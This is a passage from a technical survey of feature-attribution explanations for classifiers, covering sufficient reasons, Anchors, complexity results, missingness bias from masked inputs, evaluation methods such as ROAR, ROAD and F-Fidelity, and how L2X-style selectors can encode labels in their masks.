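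Their networks were tiny, with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. On 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features, finding a minimal reason took less than a second on average with the better of two solvers. The average minimal reason contained from 28.5% to 86.7% of the features, depending on the dataset. For networks that distinguished between two handwritten digits, finding a minimal reason took about 53 seconds on average, and the reason contained an average of 64% of the 784 pixels. The search for the smallest reason didn't finish within an hour for any digit.

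When Ignatiev and colleagues removed pixels from top to bottom, the pixels that remained were mostly at the bottom of the image. They concede that this result is logically correct but gives little idea of why the model chose that digit. Removing the pixels farthest from the centre first gave a more natural result. So even with a guarantee of sufficiency, there is still the problem of choosing among many valid masks.

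Ignatiev and colleagues also compared their reasons with earlier ones from Shih and colleagues for a US congressman whom both kinds of model classified as a Republican from 16 votes. The shortest reasons for a naive Bayes classifier contained 9 votes, while those for four neural networks contained 3 to 5. Ignatiev and colleagues count this as a success for their approach, but the reasons describe different models, and the neural networks may simply need fewer votes to predict a party.

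Testing one feature at a time is slow for large inputs, but we can't test features separately and then drop all those that pass. With four positive features, for example, the classifier still admits the applicant if we free any one of them, but not if we free all four. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates an upper limit on how much each feature could help each rival class. If, for every rival, the limits for a group of features add up to less than the predicted class's lead, we can safely drop the whole group at once. The limits can overestimate a feature's effect, so this step can keep features that an exact solver would drop.

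### Settling for a high probability

Anchors, a method that *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) introduced in an early form, looks for a rule that nearly always preserves the prediction. One of its examples is the rule that a person's education is high school or lower. Two numbers describe a rule A:

precision = the probability that f(z) = f(x), for a random input z that satisfies A,

coverage = the probability that a random input satisfies A.

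*MAnchors* (2025) describes the method's goal as returning the rule with the largest coverage among those very likely to meet a precision threshold. If all applicants are equally common, the rule "G is negative" has a precision of 0.875 and a coverage of 0.5. Adding "E is negative" raises the precision to 1 and lowers the coverage to 0.25. With a threshold of 0.95, only the longer rule is acceptable. Under the naive Bayes model's own probabilities, the shorter rule is also acceptable.

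In practice, Anchors estimates precision from samples. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that the standard version for text also minimises the rule's length instead of maximising its coverage, because calculating coverage takes a lot of computation and short rules tend to cover more.

Decision trees are a good check on Anchors because we can see which features a tree used for a given input. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) found that Anchors often included features that the tree had not used. Including them is a clear error because they can't have affected the prediction.

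Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, study a similar idea for models with yes-or-no features. They call a set S δ-relevant if

P(f(y) = f(x), given that y matches x on S) ≥ δ,

where each of the other features in y is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A sufficient reason is the case δ = 1. (The stability rate is also a share of altered inputs that keep a prediction, but it only adds features at their actual values.)

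With δ below 1, fixing another feature can reduce the share of cases in which a set keeps the prediction. In the running example, fixing feature 1 keeps the positive prediction in 7 of 8 cases. Fixing feature 3 as well keeps it in only 3 of 4, because feature 3 counts against the prediction and is now always present. The argument for a single pass of deletion therefore no longer holds, since dropping two features together might work even if we can't drop either one alone.

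*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) settles for sets from which no single feature can be removed without falling below the required probability. For small networks that distinguish a handwritten 0 from an 8, requiring a probability of 0.99 instead of certainty cut the average set from 28.8 features to 10.1, but raised the average computation time from 0.5 seconds to 345. Many of the features in the strict explanations were needed only to rule out a few rare cases.

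### What the complexity results rule out

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, for δ between 0.5 and 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is complete for the complexity class NP^PP. The NP part comes from the number of sets to search, and the PP part arises because checking even one set is hard, since it requires counting how many of its completions keep the same classification.

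Sampling removes most of the second difficulty. If we only need to tell sets that meet δ from sets that fall short of it by at least 0.1, then 220 random completions give the right answer at least two times in three, and more samples make errors rarer.

The search remains hard even with this shortcut. Unless P = NP, which few researchers believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for a model with d features and any α above zero. Returning all d features already achieves a factor of d, so a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee hardly any improvement on that.

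The smallest set is also hard to find when agreement must be certain. In their survey of earlier results, Bassan and colleagues report that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard for a decision tree and harder still for a neural network. Finding the smallest contrastive reason is easier. It can be done in polynomial time for a decision tree but is NP-hard for a neural network.

These results rule out a method that is fast on every model and always returns a set close to the smallest. It may still be possible to estimate the precision of a given mask, or to find good sets for the models people use. Wäldchen and colleagues stress that their analysis covers the worst case and that people routinely solve NP-hard problems in practice.

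*Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) gives an efficient algorithm with guarantees on the size and precision of the sets it returns. The algorithm approximates the model with a decision tree and returns the features that the tree checks for x. The full tree could be too large to build, so the algorithm builds only the part it needs for x. This is compatible with the hardness results because the guarantees hold for most random inputs, not all, and the returned set may be much larger than the smallest possible one.

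### How large a network can be verified?

For images, recent work usually restricts "every value" to values close to the original. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) defines a sufficient explanation as one that preserves the class when the other features vary within a distance ε of their actual values. If ε is 8/255, each unmarked pixel can change by about 3% of the brightness range.

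This guarantee is much weaker than the name suggests. A pixel outside such an explanation may still be essential to the prediction, as long as small changes to it don't change the prediction. With ε = 0, the empty set would be sufficient for every prediction, so the size of an explanation means little without knowing ε.

Bassan and colleagues speed up the proofs by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network outputs a range for each class, wide enough to include the original network's output. A set that is sufficient for the smaller network is therefore sufficient for the original. If the proof fails, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. The method reduced the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds for handwritten digits, and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs.

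They also tested the sets from Anchors and found that 25% were provably sufficient for digits, 17% for traffic signs and 3% for CIFAR-10 photographs. An anchor is therefore not guaranteed to be sufficient, but this doesn't show that Anchors failed at its task, since it is designed only for high precision.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) handles networks with up to 230,000 non-linear units and 17 million parameters. At this size, the solver often reaches its time limit of 60 seconds per question, and the usual procedure then keeps the feature in the explanation to be safe. On the largest network, this procedure took four hours of computation per image to explain handwritten digits, and the explanations contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average. None of those pixels had a counterexample showing that it was needed.

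Their alternative separates features for which the solver found a counterexample from those it couldn't decide, and lets the undecided features keep varying in later steps, which makes counterexamples easier to find.

| Network and images | ε | Features in explanation | With a counterexample | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 units, digits | 0.25 | 255 | 160 | 10 minutes |
| 25,000 units, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 462 | 210 | 19 minutes |
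| 230,000 units, digits | 0.25 | 457 | 207 | 74 minutes |
| 230,000 units, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 733 | 467 | 109 minutes |

Each result for the larger network is an average over only three images, and each result for the smaller one is an average over ten. Both networks had also been specially trained to resist small changes, so the results may not hold for ordinary networks of the same size.

De Palma and colleagues consider features with a counterexample more important than undecided ones, but their own nine-feature illustration casts doubt on this. The solver proves that feature 8 can vary safely together with features 1 to 5. When the undecided feature 7 can vary too, the class changes. The counterexample must therefore involve feature 7, yet the method labels feature 7 undecided and feature 8 more important.

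In 2026, Boumazouza and colleagues reported the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, using cautious bounds because exact methods were impractical. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested VeriX, an established method, on networks with 200 neurons per hidden layer. VeriX did well on medical datasets but failed in most of the image cases. The paper's own method describes whole regions of inputs with logical formulas, which can take up hundreds of megabytes for one prediction. Formulas that long may be useful to another program, but they are too long for a person to read as an explanation.

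### Inputs that never occur

A common objection to sufficient reasons is that "every value" includes combinations that never occur, so a feature may have to stay in the explanation only because one of these combinations would change the prediction. Bassan and colleagues (2026) note that critics blame the requirement to cover every value for explanations that are too large or uninformative.

One reply is to restrict the domain to cases that can occur. Suppose the university lets only applicants with good enough grades sit the entrance exam. Then nobody can have a positive E and a negative G, which rules out (+, +, +, −), the only counterexample to the mask of G alone. This makes {G} a sufficient reason for the rejection, so the explanation shrinks from two features to one.

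*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) develops this approach and shows how to reuse algorithms that don't handle constraints. A simple way is to treat every impossible input as if the model gave it the same prediction, so that it can never be a counterexample.

The guarantee then holds only when the constraint does. If the university makes an exception and lets someone with poor grades sit the exam, the explanation {G} no longer guarantees a rejection. Someone checking whether applicants can game the classifier with false information may want to include combinations that no honest applicant would have.

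Restricting the domain works best for tables with a few well-understood columns. For photographs, nobody can write rules that separate possible images from impossible ones. Keeping every pixel within ε of its original value avoids wildly unrealistic combinations, but it also excludes most realistic alternatives, such as the same animal against a different background. Sampling realistic replacements would include these alternatives, but it would give a probability of agreement instead of a proof.

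## What should stand in for a removed feature?

Masked inputs are often out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. If blacking out some patches of a photograph lowers the probability of the predicted class, those patches may have held evidence for that class, or the model may be responding erratically to black squares. Every metric that runs the model on masked inputs measures these two effects together.

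Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) show in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that the second effect can be large. ResNet-50 correctly labelled a photograph of a flatworm. When they blacked out the patches that mattered most to the prediction, the ones that mattered least, or a random selection, the label changed every time, to "jigsaw puzzle", "cliff dwelling" or "crossword puzzle". The random selection gave "crossword puzzle", which scattered black squares resemble.

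### Lost evidence or a strange input?

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) raises this ambiguity as an objection to testing models on inputs unlike their training data.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) think a stronger argument is needed. They point out that for a single trained model, it is unambiguous that replacing some features changed the output. Asking what the model would have done if such inputs were familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

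Their own objection is that the response may reflect little of what the model learned from data. Suppose we train a language model to classify single words as positive or negative, then "remove" a word by replacing it with a mask token (a special symbol for a hidden word). Every explanation now depends on the model's output for the mask token, which never appeared in the training data. That output comes largely from the random starting weights and from the designer's choices, such as how strongly to penalise large weights. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg, because people expect a feature attribution to report what the model learned from data to treat as evidence.

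The running example, z = 3α₁ + 2α₂ − 4α₃ + 2α₄ − 0.5, can show how this happens. Suppose features 3 and 4 always occurred together in the training data, so that only their combined effect, −4 + 2 = −2, ever mattered. A model with those two coefficients swapped,

z = 3α₁ + 2α₂ + 2α₃ − 4α₄ − 0.5,

gives the same output on every training input. On masked inputs, the two models can differ completely.

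| Input | Original model | Swapped model |
|---|---|---|
| All four features | 0.924 | 0.924 |
| Feature 3 removed | 0.998 | 0.622 |
| Feature 4 removed | 0.622 | 0.998 |
| Only features 2 and 4 | 0.971 | 0.076 |

Feature 3 counts against the prediction in the original model, and feature 4 counts against it in the swapped model. More data of the same kind could not settle which is right. Gradient descent gives identical updates to the coefficients of two features that always have the same value, so the difference between the coefficients stays at its random starting value. A penalty on large coefficients would shrink the difference and push both towards −1. Each explanation is correct about its own model, but which feature looks like counter-evidence depends on the random seed or the penalty.

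How much this matters depends on the question being asked. A bank that will run its model on incomplete applications needs to know how the model responds to gaps, whatever causes that response. An applicant who asks why the bank turned her down presumably doesn't want an answer that depends on a random seed. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that the seed also affects predictions on ordinary inputs, so the problem with masked inputs is one of degree.

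### What each replacement leaks or adds

In a linear model, replacing a feature's value x with r lowers the score by w(x − r), where w is the feature's coefficient. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a bright pixel (0.9) has a coefficient of 2 while a dark pixel (0.2) has a coefficient of 3.

| Replacement | Fall in score, bright pixel | Fall in score, dark pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1.8 | 0.6 |
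| Grey (0.5) | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| White (1) | −0.2 | −2.4 |

When removed pixels are replaced with black, both pixels support the prediction. With grey, the dark pixel counts against it, and with white, both count against it. Replacing a pixel with black also has no effect if the pixel is already black, which is a problem for medical scans with large dark areas.

An ideal replacement would remove the feature's information, add none of its own and keep the input similar to the model's training data. The usual replacements all fall short on at least one of these criteria.

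| Replacement | What it can leak | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Black or zero | The shape of the removed region | Hard edges and dark shapes |
| Average colour | The shape of the removed region | Flat patches |
| Blur | Rough shapes and colours | Unnatural smoothness |
| Noisy interpolation | The colours around the gap | Smooth, slightly grainy patches |
| Generative filling | Whatever the rest of the image implies | Plausible new evidence |
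| Mask token | How many words are gone, and where | A symbol that may be new to the classifier |
| Deleting words | The shorter length | New neighbours and positions for the remaining words |
| Attention masking | Gaps in the numbering of positions | Nothing directly, though the gaps may be unfamiliar |

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that researchers have not agreed on the best way to erase information. It calls blur and inpainting (filling a gap with generated content) good candidates, but warns that the kind of blur or the choice of generator may create new problems.

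For text, Hase and colleagues compared five replacements by removing random words and measuring how accurate classifiers based on the language models BERT and RoBERTa remained. They removed the same words each time, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the replacement. Accuracy stayed highest with mask tokens and with attention masking, which stops the network from drawing on the removed words but leaves the positions of the others unchanged. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 percentage points lower with zeros than with mask tokens, and RoBERTa's was up to 4.72 points lower when the words were deleted than with attention masking.

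The fifth replacement averages the prediction over plausible words for the gap, generated by a language model. Its accuracy was often more than 10 points below that of the best method, but the comparison wasn't quite fair. The other four methods took a majority vote over ten random masks per input, while averaging used only one because it is so slow. Ten masks reveal more of a sentence than one does. A plausible word can also add evidence, as when the gap in "a ___ film" becomes "dull". Lower accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the filled-in sentences were stranger.

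Generative filling has a similar weakness with images. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) returns to the classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow. If a deletion test removes the snow, the generator will put snow back, so the prediction won't change and a correct attribution will get a bad score. If the test removes the animal, the generator will probably add more snow, which strengthens the evidence. Generative filling therefore works only if the model ignores the background, which is often what the test is supposed to find out.

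### Filling gaps from the neighbours

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, looked for a replacement that is quick to compute and that a network can't easily detect. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting the four direct neighbours 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If the direct neighbours average 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the pixel becomes 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.3 × 4/12 = 0.5. When some neighbours are missing too, they solve for all the missing values together. They then add a little random noise so that a network can't detect the exact averages.

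It helps to hide which pixels were removed, because their pattern can reveal the class and a fixed fill colour leaves that pattern visible. A network trained only on one attribution method's masks, without any pixel values, classified CIFAR-10 pictures with almost 80% accuracy. With the full pictures, accuracy was 85%.

ROAD (short for "remove and debias") is their name for a removal test that uses this interpolation and no retraining. They ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01 with a fixed colour and 0.58 with interpolation. Much of the earlier disagreement therefore came from the replacement colour and not from the attributions.

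But the two orders could also agree because they share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the blurriness of an attribution map persistently affects ROAD scores. This is probably because interpolation can restore a scattered pixel almost perfectly from its neighbours, but cannot restore the middle of a large block. If so, removing the marked pixels would lose more information when a map marks an object with a solid patch than when it marks the same object with separate dots.

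*Trustworthy Machine Learning* suggests that replacing random pixels with a fixed colour may change predictions more than replacing pixels in an orderly way, because the model responds to the speckled pattern. Random rankings are then a less reliable control than they seem, since an attribution method that marks compact regions could score worse than a random ranking even if it marks the right regions.

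### How the replacement reorders attribution methods

Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, and repeated the tests with 11 replacements, including single colours, random noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled spatial frequencies. The deletion ranking depended so heavily on the replacement that a researcher could choose one to favour a particular attribution method.

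Picard and colleagues also show that the problem exists for linear models. Replacing a feature with zero lowers the score by the feature's coefficient times its value, so the best deletion order ranks features by that product. SHAP-like methods that compare an input with a zero baseline, such as integrated gradients, give this order. If we instead add random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature, only the feature's coefficient matters. They conclude that the best method is then the plain gradient, which ranks features from the highest coefficient to the lowest.

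The proof has a sign error. The noise raises each value by 0.5 on average, so "removing" a feature with a positive coefficient raises the score. The gradient's order is therefore the worst for deletion, and its reverse is the best. The main claim still holds because the best order depends on the replacement.

On ResNet50, insertion rankings were much more stable than deletion rankings. To explain this, Picard and colleagues measure how unfamiliar each masked image is to the network, using the distance from the image's internal representation to that of the nearest training image. In deletion, 80% of the score comes from steps where the image is still fairly familiar, and the details of the replacement have a large effect at those steps. In insertion, which starts from replacement values alone, 80% comes from highly unfamiliar images. The attributions that make the image recognisable in the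 fewest steps score best, and these tend to be the same whatever the starting image.

So insertion's stability isn't good evidence that it is reliable. The ranking could stay the same because the test always measures the network's response to strange images. This explanation seems plausible, but it may not apply to every network. In a smaller test on a Vision Transformer with nine replacements, the insertion ranking was less stable than on ResNet50, and deletion was as unreliable as before. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score didn't help either, since the resulting ranking of 12 attribution methods still depended on which of 10 replacements was used.

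Among the 11 replacements, those that removed more information also produced less familiar images. Picard and colleagues propose making a replacement for each network by adjusting an image until the last layer before the class scores outputs only zeros. This replacement balanced removing information and keeping images familiar better than the others did. However, they measure information removal by how low the class scores become, and the adjustment lowers those scores almost directly, so the comparison favours their method. Also, an image that is neutral as a whole may not be neutral when only one patch of it appears in a photograph.

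### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues use the term "missingness bias" for the systematic distortion that replacement values cause. They measured it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks. For ResNet-50, they blacked out patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The other network, a Vision Transformer, processes an image as a set of patches, each tagged with its position, so they dropped patches from its input without replacing them.

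When half the patches were removed at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the Vision Transformer's remained spread almost evenly over the 1,000 classes. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of ResNet-50's new labels had little to do with the original ones. The Vision Transformer still predicted related classes, and its only wrong label for the flatworm was "sea slug".

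The bias also affected explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight replacement colours and compared the top-ranked patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours. The explanations agreed hardly more than random ones would. They then removed the top-ranked patches according to four explanations of each prediction:

- the network's own LIME explanation;
- one from the same kind of network, trained with another random seed;
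- one from the other kind of network;
- a random one.

On ResNet-50, all four explanations changed the prediction at about the same rate, so the test couldn't distinguish a real explanation from a random one. On the Vision Transformer, its own explanation did best, followed by the one from its twin.

This comparison changes the network and the removal method together, so it doesn't show that Vision Transformers are immune. Picard and colleagues replaced pixels instead of dropping patches, and their deletion rankings for a Vision Transformer were unstable. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a Vision Transformer that finds a tumour in a brain scan but labels the scan "healthy" after they black out irrelevant patches, leaving the tumour visible.

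They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class with and without masking. If p is the share of complete inputs that get a class, and q is the share of masked inputs that get it, then

missingness bias = Σ q · ln(q/p), summed over the classes.

Suppose a model labels half of all complete scans "tumour", but only 10% of masked ones. The bias is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. The bias is zero when the shares stay the same, so it can miss serious errors. For example, masking could switch a hundred scans from "tumour" to "healthy" and another hundred the other way without changing the shares.

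### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues' correction, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and adjusts only its class scores:

1. Run the network on complete inputs and on randomly masked copies of them.
2. Record the raw class scores for each masked copy, before the network converts them to probabilities.
3. Fit a linear formula that turns those scores into the class the network predicted for the complete input.

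For m classes, the formula has m² + m parameters, which is 6 for two classes and about a million for 1,000. Fitting has no local optimum worse than the global one, so repeated runs reach equally good solutions. Because the bias grows with the share of missing features, Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate formula for each level of masking.

MCal was tested on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. On one of the three image datasets, the bias fell from 0.170 to 0.009. MCal often did better than retraining the network, though on brain scans retraining did best and cut the bias to 0.0007. Built-in support for missing values didn't always help, and on two of the tabular datasets it made the bias worse.

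Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often superficial, since such a simple correction can remove it. This conclusion is reasonable for the shift in class frequencies. But a linear formula can only shift, rescale and mix the network's scores. If the network gives the same scores to masked scans with and without tumours, no formula can separate them.

They also report that LIME and SHAP explanations get better sufficiency scores on the corrected model. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because step 3 trains the formula to recover the original class from random masks. Sufficiency would probably improve even for masks that mark the wrong features, so the comparison needs random masks as a control.

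MCal needs the raw class scores, which companies that sell access to a model often don't provide. The explanation also describes the network together with the correction, so if the hospital uses the network without the correction, the explanation is about a slightly different system.

### ROAR: retraining for every attribution method

The other main remedy is to make masked inputs familiar through training. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* introduced the best-known version, remove and retrain, or ROAR:

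1. Use an attribution method to rank the features of every training and test input.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, such as 30%, in all of them.
3. Train a new model on the altered training data.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test data.
5. Repeat for other shares and other attribution methods.

If accuracy falls sharply, the removed features held information that the new model could not get from the remaining features. In a check on artificial data, accuracy stayed level while the test removed only uninformative features, and began to fall when the test started removing informative ones.

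The original study trained five models for each attribution method and share, to average out random variation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used a smaller version, comparing eight methods at five shares with three runs each. This still took 120 rounds of training, and the study left out ImageNet because it would have required too much computation.

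ROAR tests a retrained model instead of the one we wanted to explain. In the earlier case, where features 3 and 4 always occur together, removing feature 3 from the original model's input changes z by 4. If an attribution ranks feature 3 first, ROAR removes it and trains a new model, which can give feature 4 a coefficient of −2 and make the same predictions as the original. ROAR would then find no fall in accuracy, so feature 3 would appear not to matter. The ROAR paper acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are gone.

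*GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of a test of whether an attribution method finds the key features of a dataset. This can help someone choose which measurements to collect, but it doesn't tell an applicant how a particular model used her application. ROAR also scores a whole set of explanations at once, so it can't evaluate a single mask.

Redundancy may explain some surprising results. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), the accuracy of retrained networks on CIFAR-10 didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were gone, for integrated gradients and two other methods. Those attributions may be poor, but the new networks may also have learned to work around scattered gaps. The paper's own method improved to about the level of Grad-CAM when its maps were smoothed. Smoothing doesn't tell us anything new about the model,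 so this fits the blurriness bias that *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds in ROAR as well as ROAD. (A retrained model can also learn to read the class from the shape of the gaps.)

A better replacement may make retraining unnecessary. Rong and colleagues ranked the eight attribution methods with and without retraining. When they removed the most important pixels first, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.15 with a fixed colour and 0.84 with interpolation. When they removed the least important first, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.94. Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD, which interpolates without retraining, and 3,903 seconds with ROAR, which retrains. ROAD also tests the original model rather than a retrained one, which is the more important advantage for most purposes.

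### Training one model on random masks

A model can also learn to handle missing features in general, without retraining for each attribution method. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with a random half of the patches blacked out in each image. Its predictions changed much less when patches were missing, and its own LIME explanation did better than the other three. Training took around 20 hours on four graphics processors. Retraining made little difference to the Vision Transformer, which already handled missing patches well.

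Hase and colleagues' version for text is called counterfactual training. For every example in a training batch, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Over many examples, the model learns how likely each label is given the words that remain, so a copy can keep its label even when the decisive words are gone.

Accuracy on unmasked inputs fell slightly, by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets. The change ranged from a gain of 0.06 points on FEVER to a loss of 1.46 on a medical evidence dataset. Accuracy on masked inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of replacement then made almost no difference.

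Counterfactual training also resolves the ambiguity between features 3 and 4. The masked copies include inputs with only one of the two features, so the data now determine both coefficients. Because the features carry the same information and are missing equally often, their coefficients are equal for any random seed.

Explanations often scored worse on the new models. The table shows LIME's scores, where 1 is the full range of a probability.

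| Dataset and score | Standard model | After counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.200 | 0.271 |
| SNLI, comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.822 | 0.753 |
| BoolQ, comprehensiveness | 0.520 | 0.363 |
| FEVER, comprehensiveness | 0.339 | 0.221 |

Hase and colleagues argue that the standard models' better scores are no reason to prefer them, because unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find masks that push the confidence close to 0 or 1, especially for methods that search for high-scoring masks. Counterfactual training can also change how the attribution methods rank. On SNLI, Anchors had better sufficiency than LIME with the standard models (0.119 against 0.200), but worse after counterfactual training (0.310 against 0.271).

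BERT, a masked language model, first learns language by predicting hidden words, so the mask token is already part of its training. But training it for a classification task normally uses only complete sentences. Counterfactual training adds masked sentences at this second stage, so we can measure faithfulness on the classifier itself rather than on a substitute for it. This comes close to meeting the condition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that training must have prepared the model for the interventions in the test.

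The match is only approximate, because the model is trained on random masks but tested on masks from an explanation method. Training on the explanation method's masks could take up to 1,000 times as many runs of the model. Hase and colleagues tried this on a small scale, and the resulting models sometimes seemed less robust than those trained on random masks.

If a bank trains its classifier on masked inputs from the start, the classifier it tests and explains is the one that makes its decisions. But retraining a classifier on masked inputs when it is already in use produces a new one, and explanations of the new classifier may not apply to past decisions.

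### F-Fidelity: testing a fine-tuned copy

For a model that is already in use, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025), in *F-Fidelity*, test a copy instead:

1. Copy the model and train it a little further on inputs with a random share of their features missing, up to a fixed limit.
2. Remove a random part of the marked features, staying within that limit, and record how far the copy's accuracy falls.
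3. Do the same with the unmarked features.

A good mask produces a large fall in step 2 and a small one in step 3. The limit on removals keeps the test inputs similar to those in the extra training. For example, if training removed at most 8 of an image's 64 patches and a mask marks 16, each test removes at most 8 of those 16. The same copy of the model can be used for every attribution method, so this takes much less compute than ROAR. Because the training masks are random, the copy also can't learn to associate a particular method's masks with the classes.

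To check the metric, Zheng and colleagues took a reasonable explanation and replaced more and more of it with noise, producing six versions in a known order of quality. A good metric should recover that order. The table shows the correlation between the known order and each metric's ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the exact reverse. Plain fidelity is the change in the original model's accuracy when all the marked (or unmarked) features are removed from its input. R-Fidelity removes random parts of them instead, but doesn't train the model further.

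| Test | Plain fidelity | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM, marked features removed | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM, marked features removed | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boiler faults, unmarked features removed | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.86 |

In the first row, plain fidelity and ROAR got the order almost exactly backwards, ranking noise above the real explanation. F-Fidelity did much better but was far from perfect. Its difference from R-Fidelity suggests that the extra training helped on that dataset, whereas removing random parts was enough on Tiny ImageNet.

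On two text datasets, plain fidelity recovered the order as well as F-Fidelity did. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that language models are robust to missing words. The large changes Hase and colleagues found seem to conflict with this interpretation, but the two studies measured different things. Telling a good explanation from one that is 20% or 40% noise is fairly easy, and a metric can do it even if unfamiliar inputs distort its scores. Distinguishing LIME from Anchors is harder, and in that comparison the distortion did change the order.

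F-Fidelity can also help to choose how many features a mask should include. Suppose the ranking is correct and the features form groups whose members are equally important. The fall in accuracy in step 2 increases as the mask grows to include the whole top group. Once the limit on removals applies, adding features from lower groups makes the fall smaller, because the test removes the same number of features but fewer of them are important. The fall is therefore largest roughly where the most important group ends. Real features rarely form such neat groups, so it is better to treat the result as an estimate.

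The main weakness is that the scores describe the copy rather than the original model. Hase and colleagues make the same objection to EVAL-X, which trains a separate evaluator model on partial inputs. A fine-tuned copy is probably a closer match because it starts from the original's weights, but agreement on complete inputs doesn't show that the two models use each feature in the same way. In the example where features 3 and 4 always occur together, the original gives them coefficients of −4 and 2, and training on random masks would pull both towards the same value. The copy could still agree with the original on every complete input, but feature 4 would count against the prediction in the copy even though it supports the prediction in the original.

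It makes sense to check first whether a copy of the model is needed. Zheng and colleagues suggest removing random features from the original model's inputs and measuring how quickly its accuracy falls. If accuracy falls slowly, they recommend the simpler metrics, which test the original model directly. If it falls quickly, as it often does for images and time series, they recommend F-Fidelity.

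## Can the choice of features give away the answer?

L2X, a 2018 method that selects features for each input, reached 96.0% accuracy on handwritten digits using one selected pixel per image. A network that used all 784 pixels reached 97.8%. The brightness of one pixel can't identify a digit that reliably. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found that L2X's choice of pixel carried the information about the digit. When they gave the same selections to a model trained to predict from the values of random sets of pixels, its accuracy was 11.4%, about the same as always answering "1", the most common digit in the test set.

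### The mask as a code

L2X trains two networks together. The selector takes the whole input and outputs a mask, and the predictor takes the masked input and outputs a class. Training adjusts both networks to make the predictor more accurate, and the mask may contain only k features. INVASE, a similar method, penalizes each selected feature instead of fixing k.

Because the networks train together, they can learn a code. The selector can identify the digit from the whole image, then mark one pixel for every 0, another for every 1, and so on. The predictor only has to learn which pixel stands for which digit. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a penalty on mask size marks at most one feature per input. When the label is uncertain, different masks can stand for different probabilities,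 and 784 pixels allow 2⁷⁸⁴ masks. An empty mask can also be part of the code, and one method in their tests marked few or no pixels for some digits, such as 1 and 7.

Models that select words before predicting have the same problem. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows a beer review that such a model correctly labelled positive after selecting only a full stop. One attraction of these models is that the predictor receives only the selected words. But the selector receives the whole text, so unselected words can still affect the prediction by influencing which words are selected.

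Liu and colleagues also trained a selector to pick out 10% of each review, without rewarding it for helping the predictor. A predictor trained on these snippets still reached about 95% accuracy on its training data, while a model trained on full reviews got about 58% of the same snippets right. They conclude that the predictor had learned meaningless patterns in the selections. However, the predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it may have partly memorised its training examples. The digit result is stronger evidence of a code, because the 96.0% was for images outside the training data.

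To prevent this, they add a third network, an attacker, which selects text that makes the predictor choose the wrong class. The predictor then learns to give every class the same probability on the attacker's selections. This resembles the further training that Feng and colleagues used on their shortened sentences.

### Features that only steer the decision

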